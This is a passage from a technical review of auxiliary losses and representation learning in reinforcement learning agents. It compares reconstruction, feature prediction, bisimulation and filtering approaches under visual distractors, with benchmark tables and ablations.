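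*Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) broke this record with Simulus, which set a new state of the art in sample efficiency for world-model agents that do not plan. Simulus adds intrinsic motivation, prioritised replay of past experience and a classification loss for rewards and returns. Agents that plan had already scored higher. Hafner and colleagues list a score of 190% for EfficientMuZero, a relative of MuZero that plans with a model trained on rewards and values, although it used altered environment settings.

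Balancing made little difference where images were clean and the important objects were easy to see. On four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which involve controlling simulated bodies, only Quadruped Run improved noticeably. The gain on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, was also marginal. Performance did not fall on either benchmark, so trying the rule carries little risk.

### Blocking gradients in Dreamer

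A test of DreamerV3 seems at first to contradict HarmonyDream, because the reward signal mattered much less than reconstruction. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, trained two altered versions of the agent on 14 varied tasks. In one, a stop-gradient kept the reward and value losses from changing the representation, though the reward and value heads still learned. The other blocked the reconstruction gradients instead.

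Performance depended mainly on reconstruction. The reward and value gradients improved it further on only some tasks. The paper presents these results as learning curves without summary scores, but *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) gives numbers for a similar test of DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games, with 200 million frames per game. The middle column shows the median score on a scale where a professional player scores 1. The last column counts a game as tied if the two scores were within 5% of each other.

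| Version of DreamerV2 | Median score | Games better / tied / worse than the full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.64 | – |
| No reward gradients to the representation | 1.68 | 15 / 18 / 22 |
| No image gradients to the representation | 0.04 | 3 / 1 / 51 |

The agent hardly learned to play without image gradients, but removing the reward gradients left its median score about the same. The mean fell from 11.33 to 6.18, though a few games with huge scores dominate it. The paper suggests that representations not specific to past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

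Both studies found that the agent needs its image loss. They differ on the reward because they tested different weights. The gradient test removes the reward's influence on the representation, while HarmonyDream raises it to 10 or 100 times the default. If the reward gradient is already tiny compared with the reconstruction gradient, removing it will change little, and the result doesn't show what a larger weight would do. Similarly, in the linear example with the wall and the block, changing the reward weight doesn't affect what the latent stores until the weight passes a threshold.

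DreamerV3 uses a different reward loss from DreamerV2, and its values are larger, but Ma and colleagues found that on RLBench it was still about a hundred times smaller than the observation loss. Their rule improved DreamerV3 on Meta-world too.

The amount of training may also matter. DreamerV2 trained for 200 million frames on each Atari game, while the lever task allowed 250,000 steps. A feature that explains few pixels can take a long time to appear in the latent state, so a stronger reward signal should help most when training is short.

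Results in the Atari game Video Pinball show how hard it is to blame a failure on reconstruction. DreamerV2 did poorly in the game, and *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* suggests that the pixel loss did little to train the model to represent the ball, which occupies a single pixel. Yet DreamerV3, which still reconstructs images, scored 940,631, compared with 775,304 for MuZero, which does not. DreamerV3 changed many other things, so the comparison doesn't explain DreamerV2's failure, but it does show that an agent can reconstruct images and still score highly when the key object is tiny.

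### Predicting features in Dreamer-CDP

If Dreamer needs a loss on its images, that loss may not have to involve rebuilding them. *Dreamer-CDP* removes the decoder and splits the encoder into two stages. The first turns the image into a continuous vector u. The second combines u with the agent's memory h to produce the discrete latent state z. After each action, a recurrent network updates the memory to h′, and a small predictor g uses it to estimate the features u′ of the next image:

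L_CDP = −cos( sg(u′), g(h′) )

The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the predicted and actual vectors point in the same direction. To guard against collapse, the agent uses the stop-gradient on u′ and trains the predictor and recurrent network with a learning rate about 67 times the encoder's. The higher learning rate approximates the fast predictor in Tang and colleagues' theory.

The researchers tested the agent on Crafter, where a player can unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, the Crafter score is

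S = exp( (1/22) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

The logarithm gives more weight to unlocking new achievements than to perfecting ones the agent already unlocks often. Raising one achievement's success rate from 0% to 1% adds 0.69 to the sum, while raising another's from 90% to 100% adds only 0.10.

| Agent | Crafter score | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% | 9.8 |
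| Dreamer-CDP without reward gradients | 12.7% | – |
| Dreamer-CDP without the dynamics losses | 6.3% | – |
| Dreamer-CDP without feature prediction | 3.2% | – |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% | 5.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7% | – |

Dreamer-CDP's lead over Dreamer on the Crafter score could easily be chance (p = 0.10). "On a par" is a fair description of the score, but the agent was trained to maximise reward, and Dreamer collected more of it. The comparison is also uneven, because Dreamer's figures come from earlier publications and it trained on 512 replayed steps for every new step, while Dreamer-CDP trained on only 32. *Dreamer-CDP* also cites an earlier agent with prioritised replay that scored higher than both, at 19.4%.

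The ablations are more informative because each changes one part of the same agent. Removing feature prediction leaves Dreamer without a decoder and lowers its score to 3.2%. Feature prediction also needs the ordinary dynamics losses. Blocking the reward gradients causes a smaller drop, to 12.7%, which shows that the reward contributes to the representation.

### Decorrelated features in R2-Dreamer

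Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, replaced the decoder with a loss that compares the latent state with the encoder's output for the same image. A linear layer first projects the latent state into a vector k of the same length as the image features e. Over a batch of 16 sequences of 64 steps each, the loss uses C_ij, the correlation between feature i of k and feature j of e:

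L_BT = Σᵢ (1 − C_ii)² + α Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

The first term is zero when each feature of k is perfectly correlated with its counterpart in e. A constant latent state has no correlation with anything, so it is penalized on every feature. The second term, with α = 0.0005, discourages different features from carrying the same information. The method comes from Barlow Twins, a technique for learning image features that normally compares two altered copies of a picture. R2-Dreamer needs no altered copies because k and e are already two views of the same moment.

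Morihira and colleagues tested the agent on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and all 50 Meta-world tasks, with five random seeds per task. On average it was competitive with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on both benchmarks, though the paper shows the scores only as curves. Removing the decoder also saved time. A million steps of one walking task took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 hours for the team's own version of DreamerV3 and 6.6 for the official one.

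Without a decoder or a replacement for it, Dreamer did poorly on the 20 control tasks. DreamerPro, an earlier decoder-free agent, learns to assign images to clusters and depends on randomly shifted copies of those images. Without the shifts, it performed almost as poorly as Dreamer without a decoder. R2-Dreamer gained little from random shifts, and halving the batch size did not significantly harm its performance.

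The team then made the important objects much smaller in five control tasks. For example, they shrank the ball in a ball-and-cup game to a twelfth of its size and the target for a robot arm to a third. R2-Dreamer clearly outperformed all the other agents, including DreamerV3. Random shifts now hurt its performance, probably because they blur the detail that the tasks require. The team designed these tasks to expose the weakness of pixel losses, so the advantage may not be as large in other settings. Still, the result fits the idea that reconstruction neglects objects that cover few pixels.

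### Is it reconstruction that matters?

Reconstruction by itself keeps the latent state from collapsing to a constant, because a constant can't reproduce a changing image. A reward loss protects against collapse much less when rewards are rare. Dreamer-CDP and R2-Dreamer prevent collapse without reconstruction and come close to Dreamer's performance, so reconstructing pixels probably isn't essential on these benchmarks.

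A dense signal alone is not enough, though. Dreamer's dynamics losses also apply at every step, but a constant latent state would satisfy them. Without the image loss, only the predictions of reward, value and the end of the episode work against this collapse. The 3.2% score on Crafter suggests these predictions are too weak to prevent it.

The target must also contain what the task requires. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes an agent that replaces reconstruction with predictions of the value and the action that led to the current state. Both provide a signal at every step. The agent performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite, but scored only half as high on Crafter. *Dreamer-CDP* attributes this to a weak action signal in Crafter. Rakelly and colleagues' theory offers a similar explanation, that a representation learned by predicting actions can leave out anything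 the agent doesn't control, such as an approaching enemy.

*MuDreamer* points out that the pixel reconstruction loss makes all the information in an observation pass through the model's hidden state. This is useful in a game where dozens of different objects may matter, but a burden when much of the image is irrelevant.

Replacing the decoder does not remove the need to balance losses. DreamerPro uses a hand-set reward weight of 1,000, and Dreamer-CDP gives feature prediction a weight of 500. Loss balancing also complicates the comparison between R2-Dreamer and DreamerV3 on Meta-world, because HarmonyDream had already improved DreamerV3 on several of those tasks just by rebalancing its losses, with the decoder still in place. A decoder-free agent that matches DreamerV3 with default loss weights might therefore still lose to a well-balanced agent that reconstructs images. Neither R2-Dreamer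 nor Dreamer-CDP, both from 2026, includes HarmonyDream among its baselines.

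## What happens when observations contain irrelevant detail?

On clean benchmarks, an agent trained with another loss in place of reconstruction can perform about as well as Dreamer. Performance differs far more between losses when observations contain irrelevant detail. In *StarWM*'s experiments, natural video behind the robot cut DreamerV3's average return on six control tasks from 826 to 165, even with three times as much training. Some models without a decoder fail as badly, so removing the decoder is not enough to prevent this.

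### How distractor tests are built

Most of these tests start from the DeepMind Control Suite, where a fixed camera films a simulated body against a plain background. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, made two harder versions, one with coloured circles drifting behind the body and one with natural video. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) combines video backgrounds with random colour changes to every object and a camera that continuously changes position and angle. The camera movement poses a different challenge because it changes how the body itself appears.

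Other tests use look-alike objects. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced ManyWorld, an environment where the agent has to move a blue block to a goal among similar blocks that sometimes hide it. Dreamer mistook a yellow distractor for the target. *AD3* (2024) uses shifted copies of the agent itself as distractors.

How a distractor changes over time matters as much as its appearance, because this determines which losses reward the encoder for storing it:

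| Distractor | Lowers reconstruction loss if stored? | Helps to predict future features? | Helps to identify the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random video frame at each step | Yes | No | No |
| A video played in order | Yes | Yes | No |
| A background that moves with the agent's actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent can do well with one kind of distracting background and poorly with another. In *StarWM*'s experiments, R2-Dreamer had the highest average return when the background videos played in order, but did worse than DreamerV3 when the frames were random. Part of the reason may be that R2-Dreamer's loss compares the latent state with features of the same image, so storing a random background can also lower the loss.

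Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, studied distractors in latent action models, which learn from videos without action labels. Such a model infers a hidden "action" from a pair of frames and uses it to predict the later frame. Information about background motion also improves that prediction, so the inferred action encodes it. On four tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, adding distractors lowered the resulting policy's return from 24% of an expert's to 8%. When the team counted prediction errors only on the agent's pixels, the policy's return was 51% of the expert's without distractors and 38% with them.

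Fechner and colleagues describe these distractors as correlated with actions, but in their formal model the background evolves independently of the agent. A camera mounted on the robot arm would be a harder case, because every action would shift the whole background. The shift would help identify the action, and a filter that keeps whatever the agent controls would also keep the background.

### Measuring states by their rewards

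Zhang and colleagues wanted an encoder that ignores anything with no effect on present or future reward. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), relies on the bisimulation distance, which measures how differently two states behave. For a fixed policy it is

d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ W(P₁, P₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the expected rewards in the two states, and P₁ and P₂ are the distributions over their next states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between any two states is d itself, so the definition is recursive.

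Suppose γ is 0.9. In state A the robot arm holds a block over the bin, and the policy drops it for a reward of 1. The arm then stays in an end state E, where it earns nothing. In state B the arm is one step short of the bin, so it earns 0 now and moves to A. Working backwards from the end gives

d(E, A) = |0 − 1| + 0.9 × d(E, E) = 1

d(A, B) = |1 − 0| + 0.9 × d(E, A) = 1.9

If the gripper loses the block on half of its moves from B, only half of the probability has to move between A and E. The Wasserstein term is 0.5, and the distance falls to 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. Repainting the wall behind the arm doesn't affect the rewards or what happens next, so the distance between two versions of A that differ only in the wall is 0, however many pixels differ.

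The difference in value between two states is never larger than their bisimulation distance, but it can be much smaller. Without slips, A has value 1 and B has value 0.9, a difference of only 0.1, but their bisimulation distance is 1.9 because the rewards arrive at different times.

DBC trains the encoder so that distances between latent states match this definition:

L_DBC = ( ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂₁, P̂₂) )²

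P̂₁ and P̂₂ are a learned model's Gaussian predictions of the next latent states, and a stop-gradient holds the model's inputs fixed. W₂ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which has a simple formula for Gaussians. The value loss also trains the encoder.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control in 2020 and later

Zhang and colleagues compared DBC with two versions of the same architecture, one with a reconstruction loss and one with a contrastive loss that predicts the future. They ran nine control tasks with 10 random seeds each and published the returns as learning curves. On plain backgrounds, SLAC, a separate agent that reconstructs images, generally did best. On backgrounds with drifting circles, DBC's performance held steady while the others' began to decline. On natural video backgrounds, DBC achieved substantially higher returns than the alternatives.

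Another experiment used a simulated car on a highway, where clouds, shadows and the time of day are irrelevant. DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent without an auxiliary loss and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns latent dynamics and rewards. DBC's final return was 46.8% higher than that of the next best agent, though with only three seeds. The reconstruction and contrastive versions did poorly.

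The advantage did not carry over to a harder benchmark. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran DBC on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, where the background, colours and camera all change. After 500,000 steps, DBC had an average return of 68, compared with 277 for DreamerV3 and a previously published 391 for CURL. The scores show that an agent trained with a loss designed to ignore distractors can still perform poorly, but they don't overturn the controlled comparison from 2020, because these agents differ in much more than their auxiliary losses.

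### Sparse rewards and collapsed distances

One known weakness is that DBC learns what matters from reward alone. Let D be the largest distance between any two states and R the largest difference in reward. The definition implies

D ≤ R + γD, so D ≤ R / (1 − γ)

If every reward so far has been 0, then R is 0 and so is D. The encoder then satisfies the loss perfectly by giving every state the same latent. An agent that has not yet put a block in the bin may lose the ability to tell the block from the table, which makes the first reward even harder to find.

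Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, identified both this collapse and the opposite failure, in which latent vectors grow without limit because the loss doesn't constrain their size. They also pointed out that DBC uses one distance between latent states and a different one inside the Wasserstein term. Together with the learned dynamics model, this mismatch breaks the conditions under which earlier proofs guarantee a unique distance.

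*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) capped the length of the latent vectors and added two signals that don't depend on the task's reward: a bonus for reaching transitions that the dynamics model predicts badly, and an inverse dynamics loss for predicting the action from consecutive latent states. The agent performed better with sparse rewards and solved some tasks with distractors on which earlier methods had failed. But Rakelly and colleagues showed that a representation trained with inverse dynamics can omit anything the agent doesn't control. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) changes the bisimulation distance so that it stays above zero when rewards are sparse, and also uses it to guide exploration.

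### Separate models for the task and the background

Another approach keeps the decoder, with its dense training signal, but limits what reaches the policy. Fu and colleagues showed why this might help by training Dreamer on a running task with world models of half, normal and double size. Model size hardly affected performance against a plain background. Performance was much worse against a complex background but improved with each increase in size, which suggests that the background was using up capacity.

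Their method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), trains two world models side by side. The task model has to predict the reward. The distractor model trains against a reward predictor of its own, so that its latent state loses any information about reward. Each model draws an image, and a learned mask M blends them:

ô = M ⊙ ô_task + (1 − M) ⊙ ô_distractor

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. With these losses alone, the task model could reconstruct the whole image while the distractor model contributed nothing, so TIA also trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image by itself. The policy uses only the task model's latent state.

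TIA outperformed Dreamer on many tasks with visual distractions, but it depends on the balance between its losses. *AD3* points out that TIA's extra reconstruction loss assumes the task occupies a small part of the image. When look-alike agents fill about as much of the image as the real one, the distractor model can dominate and swap roles with the task model.

Denoised MDP (2022) sorts information into four groups by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. The method treats only the controllable, reward-related group as useful and uses a penalty on mutual information to separate it from the rest. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), the method tends to overlook factors outside the agent's control even when they influence the reward, and its results with distractors were moderate and highly variable.

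Neither method looks strong beside a newer Dreamer. Freed and colleagues collected returns on two robot-arm tasks set in front of real indoor scenes, which stay fixed during each episode:

| Agent | Lift a cube | Turn a faucet |
|---|---|---|
| TIA | 274 | 47 |
| Denoised MDP | 155 | 71 |
| DreamerV3 | 607 | 851 |

The figures for TIA and Denoised MDP come from an earlier publication and cover only three seeds, with a margin of ±196 for TIA's first score. TIA also builds on a much older version of Dreamer, so improvements to the base agent may explain much of the difference. Even so, the comparison shows the risk of attributing an agent's whole score to how it handles distractors.

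*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) also sorts factors by whether the agent can control them and whether they affect the reward, but it keeps uncontrollable factors that affect the reward. It freezes Dreamer 4's image compressor and re-encodes the compressor's output into four groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and only the two reward-relevant groups predict the reward. On clean tasks, this raised the normalised score by 14% over the original model, to 0.199.

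### Filtering before the latent state

TIA divides information between two latent states, while two agents from 2026 are designed to keep irrelevant information out of the latent state.

TaskSense, by Islam and Huber, lays an 8-by-8 grid over the image and uses the previous latent state to set how much of each cell passes through a filter. The encoder receives the filtered image, and the decoder reconstructs only that. The filter is penalised for how much it lets through, and an inverse dynamics loss stops it from blocking everything. Islam and Huber compared TaskSense with DreamerV3 on six control tasks, with five seeds each. For the distractor test, they picked a random video frame at every step and left the camera and colours unchanged.

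| Task | TaskSense, clean | DreamerV3, clean | TaskSense, distractors | DreamerV3, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Cheetah Run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Average of all six | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

Filtering raised the average by 23% with distractors and lowered it by 9% without them. It did not solve the problem on the cartpole task, where both agents lost most of their return. Removing the background may not be the only source of the benefit. Replacing the random filter with a deterministic one caused a large drop on both tasks that Islam and Huber examined, and they suggest that training on varied partial images makes the representation more robust.

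StarWM filters the encoder's feature map instead of the image. Four attention queries select regions of the map, and only those regions feed the latent state. Inverse dynamics and a contrastive loss between consecutive frames train the attention, while a stop-gradient keeps the reconstruction loss from updating it. A second decoder stream reconstructs the rest of the image, and the agent discards this stream when it imagines future trajectories. The averages below cover six control tasks with three seeds each. Agents trained for 3 million steps with ordered video and 1 million in the other settings.

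| Agent | No video | Video in order | Random frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 165 | 247 |
| Denoised MDP | – | 96 | 109 |
| R2-Dreamer | – | 574 | 140 |
| StarWM | 794 | 437 | 472 |
| StarWM with reward prediction | – | 538 | 542 |

When the researchers removed the stop-gradient that kept reconstruction gradients from reaching the attention, performance collapsed with random frames. It also collapsed when they left out the inverse dynamics and contrastive losses.

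The filter's effect is visible in a diagnostic environment where a geometric shape appears at a random position in front of a random video frame, and the agent's actions change the shape's type, size and colour. After 15 imagined steps, a probe could identify the type of shape from StarWM's latent state 99.6% of the time. With DreamerV3 the figure was 29%, close to the 25% expected by chance. DreamerV3 did encode the shape's current position almost exactly, although that position doesn't help predict the next one.

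StarWM's contrastive loss has the weakness expected from the table of distractors, because a video played in order also links consecutive frames. On Reacher, where an arm must touch a stationary target, StarWM's return was 690 with random video frames but only 391 with ordered video. The target and the video both distinguish one episode from another, and the researchers conclude that the video dominated the contrastive signal. Adding reward prediction to the attention's training raised the return with ordered video to 789.

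### Is dropping the decoder enough?

A model can also reduce a latent prediction loss by encoding predictable distractors, as in the linear example with a slowly changing background. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) tested this in *CF-JEPA* using LeWM, a world model that predicts future latent states without a decoder or a reward. LeWM guards against collapse by pushing its latents towards a Gaussian distribution. The researchers added two coloured rectangles that slide along the edge of the image at constant speed without covering the task. They trained the models on these images, then had each model plan towards a goal image.

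CF-JEPA divides the latent state into a controllable part and an uncontrollable part. Only the predictor for the controllable part receives the action. An inverse dynamics loss puts information about actions into that part, and an adversarial loss removes it from the other. The planner then measures distance to the goal using the controllable part alone. A third model, SMWM, uses inverse dynamics on the whole latent state in place of LeWM's Gaussian constraint. Each cell gives the success rate without and then with the rectangles:

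| Task | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 → 0.07 | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.61 → 0.48 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 0.96 → 0.01 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.87 |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.81 → 0.85 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 0.87 → 0.33 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.95 → 0.95 |

On Reacher, the effective dimension of LeWM's latent state fell from 48 to about 2, and a decoder trained afterwards could not recover the arm. This is consistent with a latent state that tracks little besides the rectangles. The effective dimension of CF-JEPA's latent state fell from 42 to 13, and the controllable part of that state still showed the arm.

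Splitting the latent state hurts performance on clean images, where CF-JEPA did clearly worse than LeWM on Reacher and PushT. Byrd and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian constraint forces the model to fill the uncontrollable part of the state with something. Clean PushT has nothing uncontrollable, so useful information may end up in that part, where the planner can't use it. The Cube results are weak evidence of robust perception, because that task's controls let the planner succeed even when the camera points away from the robot.

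Freed and colleagues reached a better result without a decoder by making reward part of the objective. Their method, VIBES, targets the grouping behind the bisimulation distance, in which two histories belong together if they lead to the same rewards and the same later groups. It maximises

Σ_t [ log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | full history) + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t) ]

The adversary q predicts the next latent state from everything the agent has observed, while p predicts it from only the previous latent state and action. If q is optimal, the first two terms sum to at most zero on average. They reach zero only when the previous latent state is as useful as the full history for predicting the next one. The last term makes the latent state predict the reward.

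A latent state that stored every distractor could also meet these conditions, so the pressure to discard them comes from the encoder. It limits the length of the latent vector and adds noise to it, which restricts how much information gets through. Reward is still essential in principle, because if the reward never varied, a constant latent state would satisfy the whole objective.

On the six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with backgrounds the agents had not seen in training, the average returns were:

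| Model-learning objective | Average return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| Reconstruction in the same architecture | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |

The middle rows are the most informative because the architecture stays the same. Dropping reconstruction while keeping the reward and latent predictions accounts for about two-thirds of the gain from 417 to 701. But reconstruction did better on Walker Walk, at 639 against 574, and nearly as well on Cheetah Run. VIBES had its largest leads on the ball-and-cup task, at 844 against 144, and on Reacher, at 930 against 360. Reacher's target is outside the agent's control but determines the reward, so a reward loss favors encodings that include it.

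More capacity can make up for storing a background, at least when the background is static. On the two robot-arm tasks with indoor scenes, VIBES, with 3.3 million learned parameters, scored 562 and 757. DreamerV3, with 10.5 million, scored 607 and 851, which was not significantly different. On the cube task, 41% of the nearest neighbours of DreamerV3's latent states came from the same room, compared with 8% for VIBES, so DreamerV3 had stored the room but still had enough capacity for the task. A DreamerV3 with 0.7 million parameters scored only 435 and 105.

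### The cost of filtering

Information that is irrelevant to one reward may be essential to the next. Zhang and colleagues proved that an ideal bisimulation representation keeps every variable that affects current or future reward, so it can also be used for a new reward that depends on some of the same variables. They trained an encoder on walking, froze it, and found that it also worked for standing and running. They expect it to fail at picking up objects, because objects don't affect the walking reward and the encoder would ignore them. Freed and colleagues accept the same limit for VIBES, which has to relearn its representation when the reward changes. Dreamer 4 instead learns a general representation from video, which requires a much larger model and dataset.

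Filtering by controllability avoids the dependence on reward but can remove things the agent needs to respond to. In the ball-and-cup task, the agent moves the cup and the ball follows passively. StarWM's return fell from 948 without video to about 100 with either kind of video. Reward prediction raised it to about 300, less than a third of the return without video. Islam and Huber acknowledge a similar risk in TaskSense, which assumes the features that reveal the agent's actions are also the ones that matter for the task.

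Ignoring the uncontrollable part of a scene could be dangerous on a real robot. CF-JEPA assumes that this part never affects the controllable part, but Byrd and colleagues note that a person working beside the robot would break this assumption. The planner uses only the controllable part, so it could send the arm along a path the person is blocking. A reward-based filter would keep information about the person only if collisions or near misses had affected the reward in training.

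Fechner and colleagues chose a less drastic filter for this reason. They mask the loss but not the input, so the encoder still receives the pixels showing a cup that the gripper is approaching and can learn to use them. Masking the input would remove the cup along with the background unless the designer had listed every object the robot might touch.

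## Do contrastive and self-predictive losses help agents that do not plan with a model?

An agent that neither plans nor trains in a world model uses its auxiliary loss only to shape the representation. Researchers can therefore test the loss directly by removing it and comparing returns. Early tests found that much of the improvement credited to contrastive learning came from altering the images, which needs no auxiliary loss. More recent agents gain more from predicting future latent states and rewards, but the gain varies by task, and on some tasks the loss lowers returns.

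### Image augmentation without a contrastive loss

CURL adds a contrastive loss that compares two randomly altered copies of each image, and it also trains its Q-function on altered images. If CURL outperforms an agent trained on unaltered images without this loss, either the loss or the altered images could be the cause.

RAD, the method of Laskin and colleagues, keeps the random alterations and drops the contrastive loss. A related agent, DrQ, alters each image twice and averages the two value estimates:

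Q(o, a) ≈ ½ [ Q(o₁, a) + Q(o₂, a) ]

Here o₁ and o₂ are the altered copies of the observation o. If the camera image of the robot arm shifts by a few pixels, the value of closing the gripper should stay the same. Training on shifted copies teaches the Q-function this without a separate loss on the encoder.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, tested whether self-supervised losses add anything once an agent already has augmentation. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard agent that learns a policy and a Q-function. In each training batch, they followed the reward-driven update with a second update of the encoder on the self-supervised loss. The losses belonged to four families:

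| Family | What the encoder's output must support | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Matching two altered copies of an image | CURL, BYOL, SimSiam, DINO |
| Transformation | Naming an image's rotation, or detecting swapped frames | Rotation and shuffle classifiers |
| Reconstruction | Rebuilding the image or its hidden patches | Autoencoders |
| Transition | Predicting the action, reward or next latent state from the rest of the transition | Reward prediction, one-step self-prediction |

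The team trained each agent for 100,000 steps on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 10 random seeds. To combine tasks with different ranges of scores, they gave each agent A a relative score:

S_A = Σ_e ( x_{A,e} − mean_e ) / std_e

x_{A,e} is the agent's score on task e, averaged over the middle half of its runs. The mean and standard deviation cover all agents tested on that task. The relative score ranks the agents against one another, but it doesn't give the amount of return that a loss adds.

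No individual loss did better than DrQ or RAD. Of the 19 self-supervised variants, 11 did not improve on SAC with random crops. SimSiam and the shuffle classifier did worse than unaugmented SAC, so adding them hurt performance more than cropping helped it.

Combining losses helped only a little. Li and colleagues ran an evolutionary search over the weights of many losses and the strength of the augmentation. The best combination they found when searching on six tasks at once scored slightly higher than RAD but lower than DrQ.

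The augmentation also needed tuning. On Cheetah Run, the score rose as random crops became stronger, then fell. An auxiliary loss that appears useful with a badly chosen augmentation can therefore appear useless with a good one.

The test covered only losses that use a single image or a single transition. It left out an important kind, the multi-step prediction losses used by newer self-predictive agents.

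### Different rankings on Atari and a real robot

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven Atari games with 20 seeds. The base agent was Efficient Rainbow, a version of Q-learning designed for small amounts of data. This time, training the Q-function on altered images made the agent worse overall.

Most of the self-supervised losses also failed to help. Only reconstruction clearly improved on the plain agent, though it had not done so on the control tasks. BYOL and two reward-prediction losses did better than CURL. A combination of losses found by searching on the game Frostbite improved on the plain agent in only two of the seven games.

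The ranking changed again on a real robot arm that had to move its tip to a target. Without augmentation, the agent learned no effective policy in 100,000 steps. SAC with random crops did best, ahead of CURL, DrQ and the combination of losses found on Cheetah Run. Even the choice between two forms of augmentation did not transfer reliably from simulation to this robot.

### Losses found by automated search

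*Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) reports a better result for auxiliary losses, using a broader search. Its method, A2LS, searches for the form of the loss as well as its weight. An outer loop proposes losses, an inner loop trains an agent with each one, and the outer loop keeps the losses whose agents earn the most reward.

Each candidate loss uses some of the states, actions and rewards in a short sequence to predict others, which gives about 7.5 × 10²⁰ possible losses. In each round, the search trains agents with 100 candidates, keeps the best 25 losses and alters or recombines them for the next round. It scores each agent by its average return at five points during training, which favours losses that speed up learning.

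The researchers ran the search on Cheetah Run, Reacher Easy and Walker Walk, with a budget of 16,000 GPU-hours per task. Each candidate had only one random seed, so a lucky run could have won. To guard against this, they retrained the five best losses from Cheetah Run on all three tasks and chose the best of them:

L = ‖ h( φ(o₁), a₁, a₂, a₃ ) − ( r₀, r₁, φ̄(o₂), φ̄(o₃) ) ‖

The subscripts count time steps, h is a predictor and φ̄ is the target encoder. The agent has to predict two rewards and the next two latent states from one latent state and three actions. Action a₃ is an odd input, because the agent takes it only after reaching the last predicted state. The search therefore found a mixture of reward prediction and multi-step latent self-prediction, though its starting population was already biased towards such patterns.

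After 500,000 steps on Cheetah Run, the agent with this loss scored 613, compared with 518 for CURL and 640 for SLAC, which reconstructs images. The loss also improved performance on tasks that were not used in the search, including tasks with different simulated robots, tasks with partly hidden states, and Atari games.

The main image comparison doesn't include RAD or DrQ, so it doesn't show whether the new loss beats the best augmentation methods. But the loss also helped agents that receive positions and velocities as numbers, and image cropping cannot explain that improvement.

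### Predictive losses in MR.Q

Fujimoto and colleagues' MR.Q agent trains its encoder only with prediction losses. It combines the latent state z and an action a into a second vector, x = g(z, a). A linear layer uses x to predict the reward, the next latent state and whether the episode ends. The Q-function also takes x as input.

The design starts from a result about linear value functions. Suppose Q is a weighted sum of the features in x. TD learning then converges to the same Q-function as a linear model that predicts rewards and the next features. The error of this Q-function has an upper bound:

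|Q − Q^π| ≤ ( 1/(1 − γ) ) · max( ε_r + c ε_x )

Q^π is the true value, ε_r is the error in predicting the reward, ε_x is the error in predicting the next features, summed over all features, and c is the largest absolute weight in Q. The maximum is over all states and actions. Features that accurately predict rewards and their own future are therefore good features for the value function. With γ = 0.99, however, the first factor is 100, so a reward error of 0.01 at the worst state and action allows a value error of 1.

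MR.Q departs from this theory by using a nonlinear Q-function, predicting the next latent state without the next action, and taking its prediction target from a slowly updated target encoder. Fujimoto and colleagues tested the agent in 118 environments with a single set of hyperparameters. It had the best average on the DeepMind Control Suite, both with vector observations and with image observations. It came slightly behind TD7, a specialised agent, on the Gym locomotion tasks, and behind DreamerV3 on Atari, where DreamerV3 used 40 times as many parameters.

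The ablations, with five seeds each, give the change in average score after one alteration:

| Alteration | Gym | Control Suite, vectors | Control Suite, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the encoder on the value loss alone | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Remove the target encoder and its stop-gradient | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.86 |
| Predict one step ahead instead of several | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
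| Use squared error for the reward | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
| Return to the linear theory | −1.47 | −0.72 | −0.52 | −1.69 |

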